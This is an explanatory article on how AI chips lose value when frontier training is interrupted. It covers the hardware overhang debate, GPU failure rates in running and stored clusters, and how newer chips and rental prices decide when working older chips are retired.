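# How idle AI hardware loses value when frontier training is interrupted

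## What happens to AI hardware when frontier training stops

Companies train the most capable AI models on accelerators, or AI chips, which do the arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary computer processors. Frontier training, which is training at or near the largest scale yet attempted, uses large numbers of these chips for weeks at a time. A treaty, a safety pause, a supply shock or a lack of money could interrupt it, but the chips would remain. People have long disagreed about whether pausing AI gains time or only leads to a bigger jump when the pause ends. The answer depends partly on how useful the chips would still be one or five years later.

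### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples of AI chips in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is one addition or multiplication. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. A cluster is a set of chips joined by fast links into one machine, and clusters for frontier work have thousands of chips.

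Clusters are mainly used for training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of slowed AI development, divides a lab's computing power ("compute") between serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer, all of which compete for the same chips. A lab that stops training could therefore use its machines for other work.

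AI chips differ so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

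H100-equivalents are calculated from specification sheets, and real output can differ. The measure also isn't adjusted for age, so a hall of working H100s has the same number of H100-equivalents in 2031 as in 2023, regardless of what newer chips have come out. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which is reasonable because shipments have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of the stock. That reasoning would no longer hold if shipments stopped.

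### The overhang argument

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were free to, especially by scaling up training compute. He proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a rule caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and labs could launch a run of 10^28 as soon as the rule lapsed, the overhang is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

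AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a scenario in which a government bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, labs can train on far more compute than before, and capabilities rise extremely fast until they return to their old trend. This could be worse for safety than steady growth because researchers would have had less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have had less time to adjust to each level of capability.

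People with quite different politics hold some version of this view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because of "less of a compute overhang". If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* replies that he then rushed to build dramatically more hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks most of the world should consider superintelligence before anyone builds it, also warns that a moratorium could backfire by letting compute accumulate, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" but says a crude slowdown would probably still be better than none.

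"Overhang" can also mean the chips that become available to run many copies of a new model once its training finishes. Here it refers only to training compute.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that "Installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does" and that it doubles every six months. The paper applies this to proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. At that rate, compute would double ten times during the five-year pause, growing by a factor of about 1,000. That looks high for the world's stock of chips. Six months is roughly the historical doubling time of the compute used in training runs, whereas Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Five years of growth at that slower rate gives a factor of about 100.

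Gan's results depend on the premise that compute keeps growing during a pause. A lab that starts its research programme a year late can repeat the original schedule, month for month, with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because the total has quadrupled. Between rival countries, the same growth makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed. In the paper's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping at month 18.9. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Growing compute is the only thing in the model that shortens the catch-up time, which would stay the same with a constant stock of chips and lengthen with a shrinking one.

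Even with plenty of chips, AI capabilities may not jump when a restriction on training ends. Stein-Perlman compares two simplified models. In one, labs catch up to an underlying curve as soon as the restriction ends; in the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* delays it by *t*. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. A lab would do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, because labs cannot use the whole overhang at once if it lifts gradually.

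AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents and found only one partial case, the land speed record. The record did not rise significantly between 1939 and 1963, then rose sharply over two years once car builders could get jet engines. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers had kept developing engines without that demand. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, and the only market for TPUs, so stopping AI development may also slow hardware progress.

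*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would cut demand for chips, chip research, new factories and trained people all at once. One commenter answered that three further generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much compute per dollar after a three-year pause. That estimate is far too high, because Epoch AI's figures show performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years, or growing about 2.3 times in three years. The commenter also argued, more plausibly, that people would still want inference from existing models.

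New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better chip performance per dollar accounts for a factor of only about 1.3, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. This suggests that how much hardware accumulates during a pause depends mostly on whether buyers keep spending.

Another reply is that a stockpile left over from before the pause is a poor base for a sudden leap if it loses value quickly. Some chips fail, newer ones overtake them, owners move them to other work, and the factories that would have made their successors may turn to other products. On a scale of orders of magnitude, though, losses have to be large to matter. If half of a stockpile broke down, the overhang would shrink by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, whereas five years of continued growth would add two orders. Breakdowns alone cannot cancel an overhang while production grows at that rate,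 but they might once the factories stop.

### Four meanings of lost value

A chip's technological obsolescence, physical wear, accounting life and market price are separate things, though writers on this subject often speak of its "lifespan" as one number. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes a short useful lifespan to obsolescence and wear together, then compares it with the lifespan used in company accounts.

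Physical wear reduces the number of working chips. Obsolescence means that newer chips do the same job more cheaply, even if the old chip works as well as ever. The market price is what a buyer would pay for the chip, and it can fall or rise for reasons unrelated to the chip's condition. The book value is the part of the purchase cost that the owner has not yet charged as an expense. It declines over a period the owner sets in advance, called the chip's "useful life".

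An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, had lost no performance to physical wear if it still passed its tests near the end of 2025. Better software can improve an A100's performance two to three times over its initial version, according to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro cited in Fortune (2025). But newer hardware still outclassed it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were circumstances in which Hopper, the generation after the A100, was fine, but "Not many", SpaceDaily reported.

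The price that A100 would have sold for depended on who else could use it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that when critics questioned the lifespan of Nvidia's chips, the company pointed to second-hand buyers who use older ones for inference and scientific computing. Alpine Macro's analysts argued similarly that for inference "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality". A shortage of inference capacity could therefore raise the chip's price in the same year that a new generation makes it less suitable for frontier training. In the accounts, an owner who spread the cost evenly over five years would value the chip at zero after five years, while an owner who chose six years would still value an identical chip at a sixth of its cost.

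The overhang depends on how many chips work and how they compare with the best available. Book value has no effect on what a chip can compute, but price matters indirectly because it influences whether an owner keeps an old cluster powered, sells it or scraps it.

### Four kinds of interruption

Which losses operate depends on what exactly stops.

| Interruption | Physical wear | Obsolescence | Market price | Book value |
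|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban: chip production and inference continue | Continues; new chips make up for it | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Follows demand for inference | Falls on schedule |
| Production halt: no new chips either | Continues, with no replacements | Nearly stops | May rise with scarcity | Falls on schedule |
| Shutdown: clusters switched off or sealed | Only what storage causes | Depends on whether factories still run | Hard to establish without buyers | Falls on schedule, or at once in a write-off |
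| Cut-off: one country or buyer loses supply | Continues, with few replacements | Continues relative to everyone else | May rise inside, while the outside market carries on | Falls on schedule |

People who make the overhang argument usually have a training ban in mind. Gan's list of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing a lab includes a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all compute serving customers. Every chip that predates such a ban falls further behind newer ones, but the total stock of chips can keep growing. The overhang can therefore widen even as old accelerators become worthless for frontier training.

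A halt in chip production would nearly end obsolescence, because the newest chip on the day the factories stopped would remain the newest. Some chips could still lose value because software suits others better, but the stock would shrink mainly through wear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with control points at chip fabrication, distribution and use. A government that used it to halt fabrication would cut off spares as well as better chips. A supply shock could do the same, since TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* favours pausing hardware production because a five-year delay in opening a factory can't be made up later, whereas a delay in software can.

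Chips that are shut down avoid wear from use and degrade only from storage. A shutdown could be long, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contemplates postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades". The value of a sealed cluster at the end depends on whether chip factories kept running in the meantime. If they did, the cluster may still work perfectly, but no frontier lab will want it. If they also stopped, its machines could be among the best in existence.

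The United States has partly cut China off from advanced AI chips since October 2022, through export restrictions that it has tightened and loosened several times. Since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. In a country under such restrictions, existing chips fall behind the world's best at the usual speed, but replacements are scarce, so an old chip can be worth more there than abroad. Smuggling is a sign of that difference in value. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The interruption is milder when a company runs out of money, because its creditors can sell the cluster to another lab and the world has as many working chips as before.

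## How fast chips fail, in use and in storage

In the best published replacement counts, well under 1% of a cluster's GPUs fail each year, even though they run day and night. A widely circulated figure of 9% a year counts stopped jobs as failed chips, and the much-quoted claim that a data-centre GPU lasts three years at most rests on a single anonymous remark. Researchers know far less about chips that sit switched off, because nobody appears to have published a study of an AI cluster in storage.

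### What wears out in a running chip

The wires inside a chip are so thin that electric current slowly drags their metal atoms along, a process called electromigration. After years of this a gap can open in a wire, or metal can build up until it touches the next one. Engineers estimate how long a wire typically lasts with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × J^(-n) × exp(Ea / kT)

Here MTTF is the mean time to failure, J is the current density, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. Ea is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the process depends on temperature. A and n are found by fitting the equation to laboratory tests. Since n is usually between 1 and 2, halving the current makes a wire last two to four times as long.

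Transistors also age. Voltage across a transistor gradually traps electric charge in its insulating layer, which makes the transistor switch more slowly. Eventually the insulator can break down and conduct. Chip designers leave some margin for the slowdown, so a chip can age for years with no visible effect, then start making errors at its rated speed.

Changes in temperature damage solder joints more than steady heat does. The chip, its package and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so each cycle strains the solder between them, and eventually it cracks. As a rule of thumb, the number of cycles a joint survives falls with the square of the temperature swing, so a swing of 40 degrees does about four times as much damage as one of 20. A cluster that holds a steady load for months may therefore wear its joints less than one that keeps starting and stopping.

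An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, can correct a single flipped bit but not two in the same place. When an A100 or H100 detects an error it can't correct, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare at the next reset. Each chip can do this up to 512 times. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) tracked these errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. It found one uncorrectable memory error per 32 years of A100 operation and one per 10 years of H100 operation. The H100s have 2.4 times as much memory but no more spare rows, and eight substitutions failed because the spares had run out. None of the A100s had that problem, although their record is six times as long.

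Heat speeds up electromigration, transistor ageing and most chemical damage. Engineers describe the effect with the Arrhenius relation, which chemists first used for reaction rates:

rate = C × exp(-Ea / kT)

C is a constant for the process in question. Dividing the rate at a higher temperature T2 by the rate at a lower temperature T1 gives an acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T1 - 1/T2)]

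Reliability engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts when they don't know the exact failure mechanism. At that value, a chip at 70°C ages about twice as fast as one at 60°C and about ten times as fast as one at 40°C. These ratios don't apply to solder cracking, which depends on temperature swings, or to manufacturing defects that would have made the chip fail anyway.

### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

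The 9% figure goes back to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. In that time 419 unplanned interruptions stopped the job. Meta's engineers put 148 of them down to a faulty GPU and 72 to its memory, which makes 220 events:

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% a year

Other GPU-related causes, such as faults in the small processor that manages the chip, bring the count to 268. Epoch AI uses this number, which works out to a failure rate of 11% a year, or one failure per GPU about every nine years.

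Both numbers are based on faults that interrupted training, not on dead chips. All the GPUs in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop the other 16,383. Engineers or their software then restart the job from its last saved state, often with a different server in place of the faulty one. The count includes GPUs that hung but worked again after a reset within the hour, and a GPU that hung three times is counted three times. The paper does not report how many GPUs Meta eventually discarded. The 9% is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the rate at which GPUs fail permanently. Epoch AI likewise treats its own figure as a lower bound on how long a GPU lasts.

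According to Cui and colleagues, Delta's operators replaced four of their 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips would no longer boot, and two of their 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors and failed row substitutions. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier write-up of the same project, gives identical counts. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36% for the A100s (four in about 1,100 GPU-years) and 0.82% for the H100s (two in about 243 GPU-years).

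Over the same period, Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced. That is more than 13 errors per A100 per year, so counting each one as a chip failure would greatly overstate the failure rate. More than half of the errors were in memory management, and buggy user code can also cause these.

These failure rates are uncertain because they are based on only six failures. If failures arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from about 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. The intervals overlap too much to tell whether H100s fail faster. Delta's H100s are also part of Nvidia's GH200, a module that closely connects the GPU to an ordinary processor, and Cui and colleagues warn that separate H100s may behave differently.

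Delta's chips were also lightly used and kept cool. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and about three-quarters of the jobs ran on a single GPU. Liquid cooling held their mean temperatures to 40°C and 37°C respectively. If wear rose in proportion to utilisation, A100s in constant use would fail at about 0.7% a year and H100s at about 2%. Heat could matter more, because an air-cooled GPU under heavy load can reach 70°C. If every A100 failure on Delta had been due to ageing that follows the Arrhenius relation, running at that temperature would raise the A100s' annual failure rate from 0.36% to about 3.5%. Nobody knows whether heat caused those four failures, so the 3.5% figure shows only how much cooling might matter. A failure rate of 1% to 3% a year seems a reasonable guess for a heavily used training cluster, but a large operator would have to publish its replacement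 records to confirm it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has longer records, from older chips. Its Titan supercomputer ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for about six years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data and found that reliability depended strongly on how well each GPU shed its heat, which even details of the cooling design and job scheduling affected. Titan also needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. This suggests that a design fault can damage a fleet more than ordinary ageing does.

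Epoch AI takes a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU from the Titan work. At that rate, Titan would have had about 39,000 failures in six years, twice its number of GPUs. The figure makes more sense if many of those failures were errors the chip recovered from. Cui and colleagues decline to compare Delta directly with Titan because Titan's older GPUs lacked features such as row substitution.

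Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), Oles and colleagues studied its uncorrectable memory errors. They found a significant link with high power consumption but not with higher temperatures. A GPU that had suffered one such error was also more likely to suffer another, and they suggest that this is partly due to differences in manufacturing. The study gives no replacement rate, but its findings suggest that cooling won't prevent every kind of fault and that a minority of weak chips may cause a large share of the errors. An operator with spares could remove those chips early.

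The claim that GPUs last only "one to three years" has much thinner support. Tom's Hardware reported it in October 2024, citing a post in which the investment newsletter Tech Fund quoted an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect reportedly said that a GPU at 60% to 70% utilisation would last one or two years, three at most. No data came with the remark. For half of a fleet to die within two years, the death rate would have to be about 35% a year, nearly a hundred times what Delta's operators saw in their A100s. Delta's utilisation was lower, at 51%, but that can't account for the difference.

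Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were at 100% utilisation. This shows that some accelerators still do useful work at that age. However, he did not say how many had failed, so the TPUs still running may be a small part of the original fleet. TPUs are also a different design from Nvidia's GPUs.

### How many chips survive five years

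Suppose that chips die at a constant rate λ. The same fraction of the survivors then fails in every short interval, and the share still working after t years is:

S(t) = exp(-λt)

At a failure rate of 0.82% a year, λ is 0.0082. Over five years the exponent is -0.041, so 96% of the chips survive. The table gives the surviving share for several rates, along with the distribution of lifespans that Epoch AI assumes.

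| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% a year (A100s on Delta) | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98% |
| 0.82% a year (H100s on Delta) | 99.2% | 97.6% | 96% |
| 3% a year (upper end of the interval for Delta's H100s) | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% a year (Llama 3 interruptions treated as deaths) | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| Lifespans averaging 5 years (Epoch AI) | 99.6% | 91% | 50% |

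Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that failures had removed 7% of installed Nvidia computing power, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. It modeled GPU lifespans as normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so half of any batch fails within five years. The estimated total loss was still small because few of the chips were old. Epoch AI found that Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, made up 77% of the computing power.

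The five-year mean is the geometric midpoint between three and nine years, and the evidence for those endpoints is Titan's 2.9 years and the nine years from Llama 3. Both figures came from failures that a chip could survive, so even the 7% is probably too high. Epoch AI also ran its model with other means, and the installed total was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s with a three-year mean and 4 × 10^21 with a nine-year mean. The total grew 2.3 times a year in both cases, so lifespan matters little as long as deliveries continue.

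A constant failure rate is a simplification. Engineers usually expect a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common at first, settle at a low level for years, and rise again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the start of that curve on Delta. The system had a critical error about every nine minutes during testing, compared with one every 1.4 hours in regular service. The operators replaced some hardware during the tests, and the count of four A100s excludes those replacements. If a pause began just after a large delivery, many chips would not yet have been through this early phase.

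Delta's data cover 895 days, less than two and a half years, which is too short to show late wear-out. The error rate for its A100s varied over that period but had no clear trend. Extending a rate of 0.36% to five years assumes that late wear-out doesn't begin in the third or fourth year. Google's old TPUs suggest that this is true of at least some designs. There is hardly any evidence for a ten-year interruption.

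The formula also treats chips separately, but clusters lose them in groups if nobody makes repairs. At 0.82% a year, 4% of GPUs would be dead after five years, but 28% of eight-GPU servers would have at least one dead GPU. Retiring every affected server would remove seven times as much capacity as the chip failures alone. Technicians could avoid most of that loss by moving good GPUs out of broken servers, if the modules are removable and the parts are compatible. Fans, pumps, power supplies and cables need replacing too. Of Meta's 419 interruptions, 151 were unrelated to GPUs, including 35 caused by faulty network switches and cables.

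Faults that a reset can fix make GPUs unavailable only temporarily, so they do not add up from year to year. On Delta, a GPU server was unavailable for an average of nine or ten minutes a day. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s and took 2.2 hours to recover from each failure. Keeping the job available 99.9% of the time would require about 5% more GPUs as spares, or 2% if recovery took five minutes. A frontier run at the end of a pause would need spares like these in addition to replacements for any chips that had died. An ageing cluster might need more spares.

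### Hardware that is switched off

Electromigration needs a current and most transistor ageing needs a voltage, so both stop when the power goes off. Some of the charge trapped in a transistor also leaks away, which undoes part of the ageing. Solder joints stop wearing too, as long as the room temperature stays fairly steady. A server that is powered on but has no work avoids only some of this wear. Cui and colleagues note that memory errors and errors in the links between GPUs can occur even when no workload is running.

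Moisture carries on regardless. It seeps into plastic packages and helps to corrode the metal inside. A common model, Peck's relation, combines the Arrhenius term for temperature with one for humidity:

time to failure = B × RH^(-n) × exp(Ea / kT)

RH is the relative humidity, B is a constant and n is typically about 3. A part would then last about eight times as long at 30% humidity as at 60%. Sulphur compounds in polluted air also corrode exposed silver and copper, and damp makes this worse. A working data centre controls its air, and the warmth of its machines helps keep them dry. An owner who turns off the air conditioning to save money during a shutdown may remove the chips' main protection.

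The electronics industry has long experience of storing loose components. J-STD-033, the standard for moisture-sensitive parts, gives chips in sealed dry packs a shelf life of at least 12 months, because trapped water can turn to steam and crack the package when a factory solders the chip to a board. Baking the chip can usually drive the water out, so the limit isn't an expiry date. IEC 62435, an international standard, and JEP160, guidance from the industry body JEDEC, both cover storage for longer than a year. Spare accelerators in dry packs should therefore keep for years.

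Assembled equipment is a harder case, and the classic work on it is military, since missiles and radios spend most of their lives switched off. *Impact of Nonoperating Periods on Equipment Reliability*, a 1985 US Air Force report, gives failure rates for parts in storage, adjusted for temperature, part quality and how often someone switches the equipment on and off. Frequent test runs therefore add to the risk of failure. The report predates HBM and modern packaging by decades, so its numbers don't apply to an H100, though its general approach probably does.

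The parts around the chip are likely to fail sooner. Electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the current in many power supplies, contain an oxide layer that weakens when no voltage is present. After a few years in storage, they may leak current or fail at switch-on unless a technician first raises the voltage slowly. Lead-acid batteries in backup power systems lose charge on their own and are permanently damaged if nobody recharges them every few months. Batteries and power supplies are cheap to replace compared with accelerators, but a cluster can't start without them.

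Liquid cooling needs more care than air cooling. The coolant is often water mixed with glycol and chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. When it stops moving, those chemicals can run low in places, bacteria can form a film, and metal can corrode and shed particles. The channels in the cold plates that sit on the chips are a fraction of a millimetre wide, so debris can block them. The coolant could also freeze in an unheated hall. The safest course is to drain the loops, dry them and fill them with nitrogen, but a sudden shutdown may leave no time to plan for this.

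Solid-state drives can lose their data without power, because they store it as electric charge that slowly leaks away. JEDEC's standard JESD218 requires an enterprise drive to hold its data for three months at 40°C after it has used up its rated number of writes. A newer or cooler drive should hold data for much longer. An idle cluster could lose model weights, training data or its configuration this way if nobody had copied them to tape or another lasting medium. The accelerators would not be harmed, and the drives may still work.

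Many faults would appear only at restart, when parts heat up quickly, power supplies take a surge of current, and water can condense on cold metal if warm, damp air reaches it. The four A100s that Delta's operators replaced had failed to boot, a fault that goes unnoticed while a machine is off. An owner could limit the damage by warming and drying the hall before powering up a few racks at a time.

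Warranties can also expire during storage, since they usually run from the date of delivery and often last three to five years. A cluster that was two years old when it went into storage could have no warranty after a five-year pause. Its manufacturer might no longer supply parts or update the software, and the technicians who knew the installation would probably have left.

### Machines that people have idled and restarted

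China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining caused the largest known simultaneous shutdown of specialised computers. Miners use chips that can only do the calculation that secures the bitcoin network. The network's total computing power can be estimated from how quickly miners complete new blocks. It fell by about half between May and early July 2021, as provincial authorities closed the mines, and recovered by about December.

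Many owners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Others kept running theirs in secret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the network fell from over 40% to almost nothing in July, then recovered to about a fifth by September. Evidently, many machines still worked after weeks or months without power, including some that had been shipped long distances.

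The recovery doesn't give a survival rate, because the total combines old machines that restarted with new ones that reached miners during those months. Mining machines are also much simpler than AI servers. They have no HBM and no fast links to thousands of other machines, and one that loses a circuit board can often keep mining with its remaining boards. They were also idle only briefly compared with a pause of several years.

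AI chips have also sat unused for lack of electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it had nowhere to plug in. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, as much as 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Neither Microsoft nor the Chinese operators appear to have published how many idle chips failed when they went into service.

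Any loss rate for a stored AI cluster must therefore be inferred from its parts. Dry, cool storage stops the main forms of wear in the chips, so a carefully prepared cluster might well lose fewer chips each year than a running one. If its owners simply switched it off, with coolant in the pipes and no control of the air, it could need new pumps, batteries and power supplies before anyone could tell how many accelerators still worked. Factories could still make most of those parts even if a treaty had stopped AI chip production.

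## How newer chips lower the value of working older ones

Obsolescence can lead an owner to switch off an H100 that still works. How soon that happens depends on how fast better chips arrive and how strong demand is for computing time. In 2026, demand was so strong that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, went up.

### When switching off a working chip makes sense

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy, lists a cloud company's costs as software, security, electricity, other operations and, above all, recovering its investment in chips, buildings, cooling and networks. Switching off installed chips doesn't recover that investment, so an owner deciding whether to keep a chip running needs to consider only its cash cost, meaning the hourly cost of power, space and upkeep. The chip should stay on as long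 as it rents for more than that.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, including the purchase. Suppose $0.40 of that is the cash cost of running the chip. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 11 cents an hour, leaving 29 cents for space, staff and parts. If the rent fell to $1.00 an hour, nobody would buy a new H100 at the original price, but someone who already owned one would still make 60 cents an hour after running costs.

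The chip's value to its owner is the sum of these margins over its remaining life, with later years discounted:

V = Σ 8,760 × (p_t - c_t) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the hourly rent in year t, c_t is the hourly cash cost, r is the annual discount rate and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. T is the last year in which the rent exceeds the cash cost. The formula assumes that the chip always has a customer and is worth nothing as scrap.

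The table applies it to an H100 over three years, with a cash cost of $0.40 and a discount rate of 10%. The highest rent is the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The middle rent is the October 2025 low for one-year contracts. The falling path uses two prices from Dylan Patel's illustration of obsolescence for the first two years, then extends the decline to $0.50 in the third.

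| Hourly rent over three years | Value of the chip today |
|---|---|
| $2.74 throughout | about $51,000 |
| $1.70 throughout | about $28,000 |
| $1.00, then $0.70, then $0.50 | about $7,600 |

The chip is equally fast in all three rows, yet its value varies almost sevenfold.

Newer chips lower the rent because customers care about the work done, not the hours. If a new chip does s times as much work per hour, a customer who can get one has no reason to pay more for the old chip than:

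p_old = p_new / s

SemiAnalysis calculated that Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, must be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to beat it on total cost. This implies that a GB200's full cost is about $2.24 an hour. If the supply of GB200s were unlimited, competition would push their rent towards that level. For a training job that ran twice as fast on a GB200, an H100 would then be worth $1.12 an hour. That is above its cash cost of $0.40, so its owner would keep it on. The H100's rent would fall to its cash cost only if the GB200 were 5.6 times as fast.

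The gap is much wider for some inference. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running DeepSeek R1, an openly available language model, when each user receives 54 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A million tokens cost $0.082 on a GB200 and $0.59 on an H100, a ratio of 7.2. At that ratio, an H100 would be worth about 19 cents an hour, less than its cash cost. With unlimited GB200s on the market, an H100 could be worth running for training but not for this kind of inference.

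How long an old chip stays worth running depends on how quickly its rent falls. If it falls at a constant rate g, from p_0 today, it reaches the cash cost after:

T = ln(p_0 / c) / g

Dylan Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising prices by 50% to 100%. The cost of a given amount of work would then fall by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.7 every two years. If an H100's rent fell at the same rate, it would drop from $2.00 to $0.40 in about eight years at the slow end of that range and just over three at the fast end. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI estimates, the same drop would take 5.8 years.

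### When power or space is scarce

An owner with spare power can install new chips and keep the old ones running beside them. If a site already uses all the power it can get, something has to come out before anything new goes in. The owner should then compare earnings per kilowatt, and the new chip has to cover its own purchase as well. Replacement pays if:

(p_new - f_new) / w_new > (p_old - c_old) / w_old

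Here w is the power each chip draws, including its share of server and cooling power, and f_new is the new chip's full hourly cost, including its purchase. The formula excludes the old chip's purchase price because that money has already been spent.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts about 24,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell model, in a 50-megawatt site, or 2.1 kilowatts each. If a GB200 draws about the same, it uses as much power as one and a half H100s. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 earns $2.34 an hour above its cash cost, or $1.67 per kilowatt. To earn as much per kilowatt, a GB200 would have to bring in $3.51 an hour above its full cost of $2.24. An owner short of power would therefore gain by replacing working H100s once GB200s rent for more than about $5.75 an hour.

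By mid-2026 the market was close to that point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, writes that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s. That is about $11.20 per chip-hour, which he says was roughly twice the spot price. At a spot price of about $5.60, H100s would be just worth keeping installed. An owner who could get a contract like SpaceX's would do better to replace them with newer chips, even though the H100s still make money.

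This second rule can lead an owner to retire chips years before the first one would. But a buyer with spare power could still run the same H100s profitably, and the money from selling them would make replacement even more attractive to the first owner. Old chips would tend to move to places where power is plentiful. Owners would scrap many working H100s under this rule only if power were scarce everywhere.

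### What happens when better chips stop arriving

Both rules depend on what newer chips can do and how many reach the market. A ban on frontier training would not by itself stop better chips from being developed and sold, so older chips would continue to lose value.

If chip design stopped but factories kept making the latest model, s would stay fixed. The supply of those chips would grow until their rent approached their full cost. In the training example, the H100's rent would fall to $1.12 and then level off. Since that is well above its cash cost, owners would run H100s until they broke. Obsolescence would still cause one last drop in value, which could be large if the newest chips had been scarce when design stopped.

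If chip production stopped too, the supply of newer chips would be fixed, and their rent would no longer have to fall towards the cost of making another. Old chips would still be slower than new ones by the same factor, but the rent for both could rise with demand.

A pause in chip design would take time to affect the prices of old chips. Nvidia introduced a version of Rubin, its next generation of chips, for scientific simulations in November 2026 and expects it to be available in 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). If all design work stopped tomorrow, chips this far along could still come out for a couple of years, so a short pause might not visibly affect old chip prices.

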